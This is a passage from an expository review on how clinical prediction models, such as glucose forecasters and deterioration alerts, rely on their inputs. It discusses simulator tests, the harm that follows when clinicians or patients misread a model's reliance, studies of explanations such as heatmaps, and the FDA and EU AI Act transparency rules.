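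Adding carbohydrate to the input when glucose was low raised nearly every forecast from every model or left it unchanged, as it should. But a model that had learned only associations would also pass this test, because carbohydrate both raises glucose and accompanies rising glucose in the records. The insulin test is more informative because insulin's association with glucose and its effect on glucose have opposite signs.

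The score of 0.85 offers limited reassurance because a forecast that doesn't change counts as correct. DLinear, whose forecast doesn't change, would have scored 1. PMB-NN's response was also small: 2 extra units of insulin lowered its 60-minute forecast by a median of 3.9 mg/dL. Raising the active-insulin input by 2 units without adding a bolus lowered the forecast by only 0.36 mg/dL, and the forecast moved in the expected direction in only 57% of cases. Each data-driven model was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

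Even a model designed for "what if" questions can have this problem. In *SSMCGM-Stream*, Isaac and Patel (2026) trained such a model on data from people with type 1 diabetes to forecast glucose under planned meals, exercise and insulin. The model delays and spreads out the effect of each dose, much as the filters in the earlier network do. When they entered an insulin dose on its own, the predicted glucose rose and then fell, with a larger fall at higher doses. Insulin doesn't raise glucose first, so the initial rise probably comes from the meals that usually accompany a dose. Isaac and Patel warn against interpreting this curve causally, because correction doses without a meal occurred in only about a third of cases.

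They list three conditions for interpreting the model's "what if" predictions causally. The planned dose must mean the same thing as the doses in the data (consistency). Among people with the same recorded history, those who took more insulin must not differ in other ways that affect glucose (exchangeability). People with that history must sometimes have taken each of the doses being compared (positivity). Unlogged meals violate exchangeability, and a patient who always takes one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate violates positivity.

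### A simulator as the reference

A simulator can run the same person through the same afternoon twice with different doses, which is impossible with a real patient. How useful the results are depends on the question.

A simulator is a sound reference for the direction of insulin's effect, because the physiology is not in dispute. The forecasters in Namazi and Shakeri's test were trained on the simulator's own patients, with no missed log entries, and still got the direction of the effect of basal changes wrong. There is no reason to expect them to do better with real patients' records, where the same kind of controller decides the doses.

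The size of the effect is less certain because it varies between people and days. Exercise increases sensitivity to insulin, and stress, illness, alcohol and the menstrual cycle also affect glucose. Records often contain too little information to measure a person's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues fitted their equation repeatedly to resampled days from each person's records. The level to which glucose tends to return was stable in every case, but the strength of the insulin response was stable in only 72% of the recordings with basal data and 83% of those without. ReplayBG fits its physiological model to eight hours at a time. The improvement in time in range to 80.7% therefore depends on how accurately the model captured the woman's response to insulin from those few hours, and could be overestimated or underestimated.

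A simulator is also a weaker check on a model that shares its assumptions. PMB-NN's training pushed it towards an equation in which insulin lowers glucose, so its score in the bolus test partly measures how well that training worked. The filters in the better of the two LSTM networks approximate the absorption of insulin and food, which ReplayBG also models. Agreement between model and simulator is still useful to a developer who wants forecasts that follow known physiology, but it can't reveal an error in the physiological assumptions they share.

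Failing in a simulator is therefore a good reason not to use a forecaster for dosing, but passing is not enough to justify using it. Checking the size of the response requires real doses that were set independently of meals and of any controller. Researchers could, for instance, randomly vary correction doses within a range that clinicians consider safe, then compare the average difference in later glucose with the difference the forecaster predicts for the same people. This would test whether the forecaster's response is right on average, but not whether it is right for any one patient.

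## What follows for patients when reliance is misread

A wrong belief about which signals a model relies on can harm patients even if the model's predictions have not changed since it was approved. Clinicians may stop checking a signal because they think the model already uses it, or a patient may try to change something that has no effect on the disease. Researchers have observed some of the steps between such a belief and an injury but only inferred others, and this difference matters when deciding how much to worry about each error.

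### Four errors

A clinic that wrongly believes a model uses a signal may miss a patient's deterioration. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a US Food and Drug Administration town hall, gives the example of software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. A clinic using such software might reasonably stop asking a nurse to review the oxygen readings. If the model relies only on heart rate, a patient whose saturation falls from 95% to 87% while a beta-blocker keeps the heart rate at 70 will trigger no alert. This missed deterioration is an inference, but it is well documented that an input can have no effect on a model's predictions. For instance, the insulin records had no effect on DLinear's glucose forecasts.

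The opposite error is to believe that a model doesn't use something when it does. The model from the section on patients' records adds 0.5 to the log-odds whenever anyone orders a lactate test. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, a patient with a normal lactate whose predicted risk would have been 10% now gets 15.5%, although nothing about the patient has changed. If a shortage of test kits later stops the testing, the predicted risk drops back, perhaps below the threshold for an alert. A faulty sensor can shift predictions in the same way if nobody knows that the model uses it.

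This kind of hidden reliance is also documented. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a research group on causality in health care, shows a brain-scan model that used the patient's eyeball to classify a cancer correctly. The flaw is common enough that developers now often remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. The EEG classifier trained with a planted shortcut is another example. The harm to patients from a change in equipment or testing habits is again inferred, but the only further step needed is for someone to act on the changed prediction.

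Someone may also know that a model uses a signal but be wrong about whether the signal raises or lowers a patient's risk. For example, some pneumonia models predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. A doctor who trusted those models might have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had kept their risk low.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that three common ways of handling earlier treatment can lead to misreadings like this: including treatment as a predictor, restricting the data to people on a certain treatment, and ignoring treatment. They want developers to state the treatment conditions under which a model's predictions hold. The asthma pattern is documented, but researchers noticed it before anyone used the models on patients. The poor insulin advice from forecasting models with the wrong sign is also documented,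 though only in simulators.

The last error is telling a patient that changing the signal will change the disease. The best evidence that this error can kill comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which did not involve a prediction model. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors in the trial gave survivors drugs to suppress them. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. A model trained to predict death in such patients could rely on extra heartbeats, predict accurately, and pass every test of reliance, but advice to suppress those heartbeats with these drugs would still be deadly.

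Explanations of a model's predictions encourage this mistake. In an example from CHAI, a tool lists low blood pressure as the leading contributor to a sepsis prediction. A clinician will be tempted to conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure. That may be true, but the tool describes only what the model used. Harm from clinicians or patients acting on such conclusions is much less well documented than the harm from the heart drugs.

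### When the reader is a patient

There are fewer chances to catch each of the four errors when decision support is patient-facing. A patient using an app at home may not know that a prediction is strange, and usually can't check it as a doctor could, by doing an examination, repeating a test or asking a colleague.

Home sensors also fail in ways that hospital equipment rarely does. Straps work loose, batteries run down, and people lie on their glucose sensors at night, which can make the reading falsely low. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors had been giving incorrect low readings over extended periods. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected. Even without a prediction model, people who believe a false low may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do need. A model that relies heavily on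 the latest reading would carry the error into its advice. A developer can test for that by lowering a few readings by 40 mg/dL and checking how much the advice changes.

Patients also decide when to measure, and may take ten readings in an evening when they feel unwell but none for a week when they feel fine. If the model relies on the number of readings, as hospital models can rely on the number of lab tests, an anxious but healthy person could get a higher predicted risk just for checking often. How often this happens is unknown.

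Patients can easily mistake an explanation of their predicted risk for advice. "Your risk is high, mainly because of your resting heart rate" describes how the model calculated the risk, but the obvious response is to try to lower the heart rate. One patient might exercise more, which is probably harmless. Another might take an extra beta-blocker. A third might lie down for ten minutes before the next reading, see the predicted risk fall, and decide not to call the doctor. The app could state that heart rate affected the estimate and that lowering it may not lower the risk, but it would take an experiment to find out whether patients understand this.

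Most of the available experiments don't measure how misreading a model's reliance affects patients. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. The models date from 2024 and the study didn't vary the explanations, but it shows that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of what its users conclude.

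*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* comes closer to testing explanations. Eighty psychology students played patients with abdominal pain. A simulated system first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, which was the most likely condition but wrong, then changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease after weeks of worsening symptoms. The design is realistic because patients often meet a system that is wrong before it is right. But students with invented symptoms risk nothing by following bad advice, and measuring satisfaction and trust doesn't show when a real patient would have gone to a doctor. To learn that, researchers would have to give patients different explanations of the same prediction and record what they do next.

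### Can explanations expose a faulty model?

The best-known test with clinicians is a randomised survey by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. It involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases had no AI prediction, to measure baseline accuracy. In another six, the clinicians saw a model's prediction, and half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

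| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heatmap (points) | Change in accuracy with heatmap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the percentage points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from heatmaps, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

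The result comes from an online survey with no real patients, and it applies to one kind of explanation, the heatmap. A heatmap marks a place on an X-ray, but the clinician has to guess which feature there affected the model's estimate. Far more people might have noticed the bias if they had read a sentence such as "this model's pneumonia estimate rises by 30 points if the patient's age is changed to 80". That sentence would also have been based on an intervention on the model's input rather than an attribution score.

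Later work gives little reason to expect more from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, it could have come from looking at the scans again.

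People may like an explanation without being better protected by it. In another of the eight studies, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps as highly understandable and trustworthy, but Grad-CAM did worst of the methods when Arends and colleagues altered ECGs. A third study randomly assigned 118 people who weren't medical experts to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction, though higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

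Experiments that test explanations need to include wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, any explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will raise accuracy, even if the explanation is meaningless. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends testing different types of AI error.

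One study suggests that explanations may help people even when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training reading radiology reports. In tasks where both the person and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction moved people towards the right answer. The paper suggests that explanations prompt people to reflect on their own decisions. But people who start out wrong can only stay wrong or improve, so a fair assessment would also count how often explanations led people away from right answers.

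### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explaining individual predictions to clinicians is the wrong goal. They argue that current methods can't reliably show why a model made a particular prediction, and that readers fill the gaps with their own assumptions. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend thorough validation on data from inside and outside the hospital, and see explanation methods as tools for developers and auditors. Their view has some support from medical practice, where doctors use many drugs that trials have shown to work but whose mechanism is unclear, and from Jabbour and colleagues' results.

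Validation covers only the conditions that someone tested. The pneumonia detector that recognised the emergency room's X-ray device, for example, could pass validation and then fail when the hospital replaced the device. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, lists new devices, altered data pipelines and shifts in the patient population among the changes that can invalidate earlier assumptions. Ngwu recommends further validation through a local check before use, a trial period in which nobody acts on the output, and continued monitoring, along with a named person who has the authority to switch the model off.

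Monitoring works, but some patients go without warnings before it detects a problem. Suppose 20 patients a month deteriorate at a hospital whose model normally catches 80% of them, so it misses four. A new sensor lowers this to 60%, so it misses eight. If nothing had changed, eight or more misses would still occur by chance in about 3% of months. One bad month is therefore suggestive at best, and by then four extra patients have gone without a warning. A test that simulated the new sensor's readings could have revealed the problem beforehand, but only if someone had thought to simulate that sensor.

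Others would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a complicated model unless it is identical to that model. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model shows the benefit of a readable model, because people could see the asthma pattern in it. This approach is harder to use with waveforms and images. People can also miss a readable model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

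The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ghassemi and colleagues object to explanations shown to a clinician for one patient, while most of the tests in the preceding sections are for developers and auditors, who can run them on thousands of records before the model is used in patient care. Simulating a changed sensor is arguably a form of validation. It is still disputed whether these tests catch failures that ordinary validation misses, and whether any explanation helps the clinician at the bedside.

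To address the first question, researchers could give several teams the same candidate models. Some teams would choose using validation alone, some would add tests of reliance, and some would build readable models. The teams' models would then run silently in hospitals with different devices and testing habits, while the researchers counted missed deteriorations and false alarms. Ghassemi and colleagues' position would be much stronger if the teams that tested reliance did no better, but validation alone would be hard to defend if they did clearly better.

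For the person at the bedside, both the model and the explanation should vary:

| | Faithful explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | Do people accept good advice? | Do people reject good advice? |
| **Faulty model** | Do people catch the fault? | How many catch it anyway? |

An explanation is useful if people catch more faults in the lower left cell than in the lower right, without rejecting more good advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used part of this design. In ten cases, clinicians saw a suggested insulin dose with an explanation in which the researchers had randomly re-paired the inputs and their contributions, without telling the clinicians that it was faulty. This can show whether clinicians read explanations critically, but ten cases are few, and spotting a bad explanation is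 different from spotting a bad dose.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, decision support software escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in guidance dated 29 January:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a blood pressure result or a clinical guideline.
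3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third criterion and is therefore a device. One example from the FDA town hall is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates, glucose and planned activity. Software that analyses hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate to warn a clinician of deterioration is also a device, partly because repeated measurements form a pattern. But the FDA doesn't review every device, because it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software.

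Some consumer products fall outside these rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that, under separate guidance from January 2026, products that estimate heart rate, blood pressure or glucose without piercing the skin may count as general wellness products. They must be intended only for wellness uses and meet further conditions. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) notes that some may still show trends and send notifications recommending a follow-up evaluation. Patients could find it hard to tell such a notification from medical advice.

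For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain their relevance, describe how they developed and validated the algorithm, and flag missing or corrupted data. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and considers software for urgent decisions to fail the criterion. These recommendations aren't binding, and none involves changing an input and reporting what happens to the output. A list of inputs could lead readers to make the first of the four errors, because it would include oxygen saturation whether or not the model relied on it. "Relevance" here concerns whether an input is associated with the disease, not whether the model relies on it. For example, the FDA doesn't extend lenient treatment to a heart-risk calculator that uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

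The rules for generative AI may change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), risk under the paper's approach would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants it refined.

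Article 50, one of two relevant sets of transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act, requires that users know when they are interacting with an AI system. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A health chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, but Article 50 does not require it to disclose which symptoms affected its answer.

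Article 13 goes further for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Their design must be transparent enough for deployers (hospitals and other professional users) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output. The Act's definition of deployers excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so these instructions aren't written for a patient at home.

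The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed this duty for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Legal 500 reports that products already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment may also narrow the duty, because it allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details for medical devices, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*.

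Neither Article 13 nor Article 50 requires evidence of reliance. The closest requirement is in Annex IV, under which the technical documentation of a high-risk system must cover "the relevance of the different parameters". The annex doesn't prescribe a method for establishing that relevance, so a manufacturer could presumably submit a chart of SHAP scores instead of the results of an intervention.
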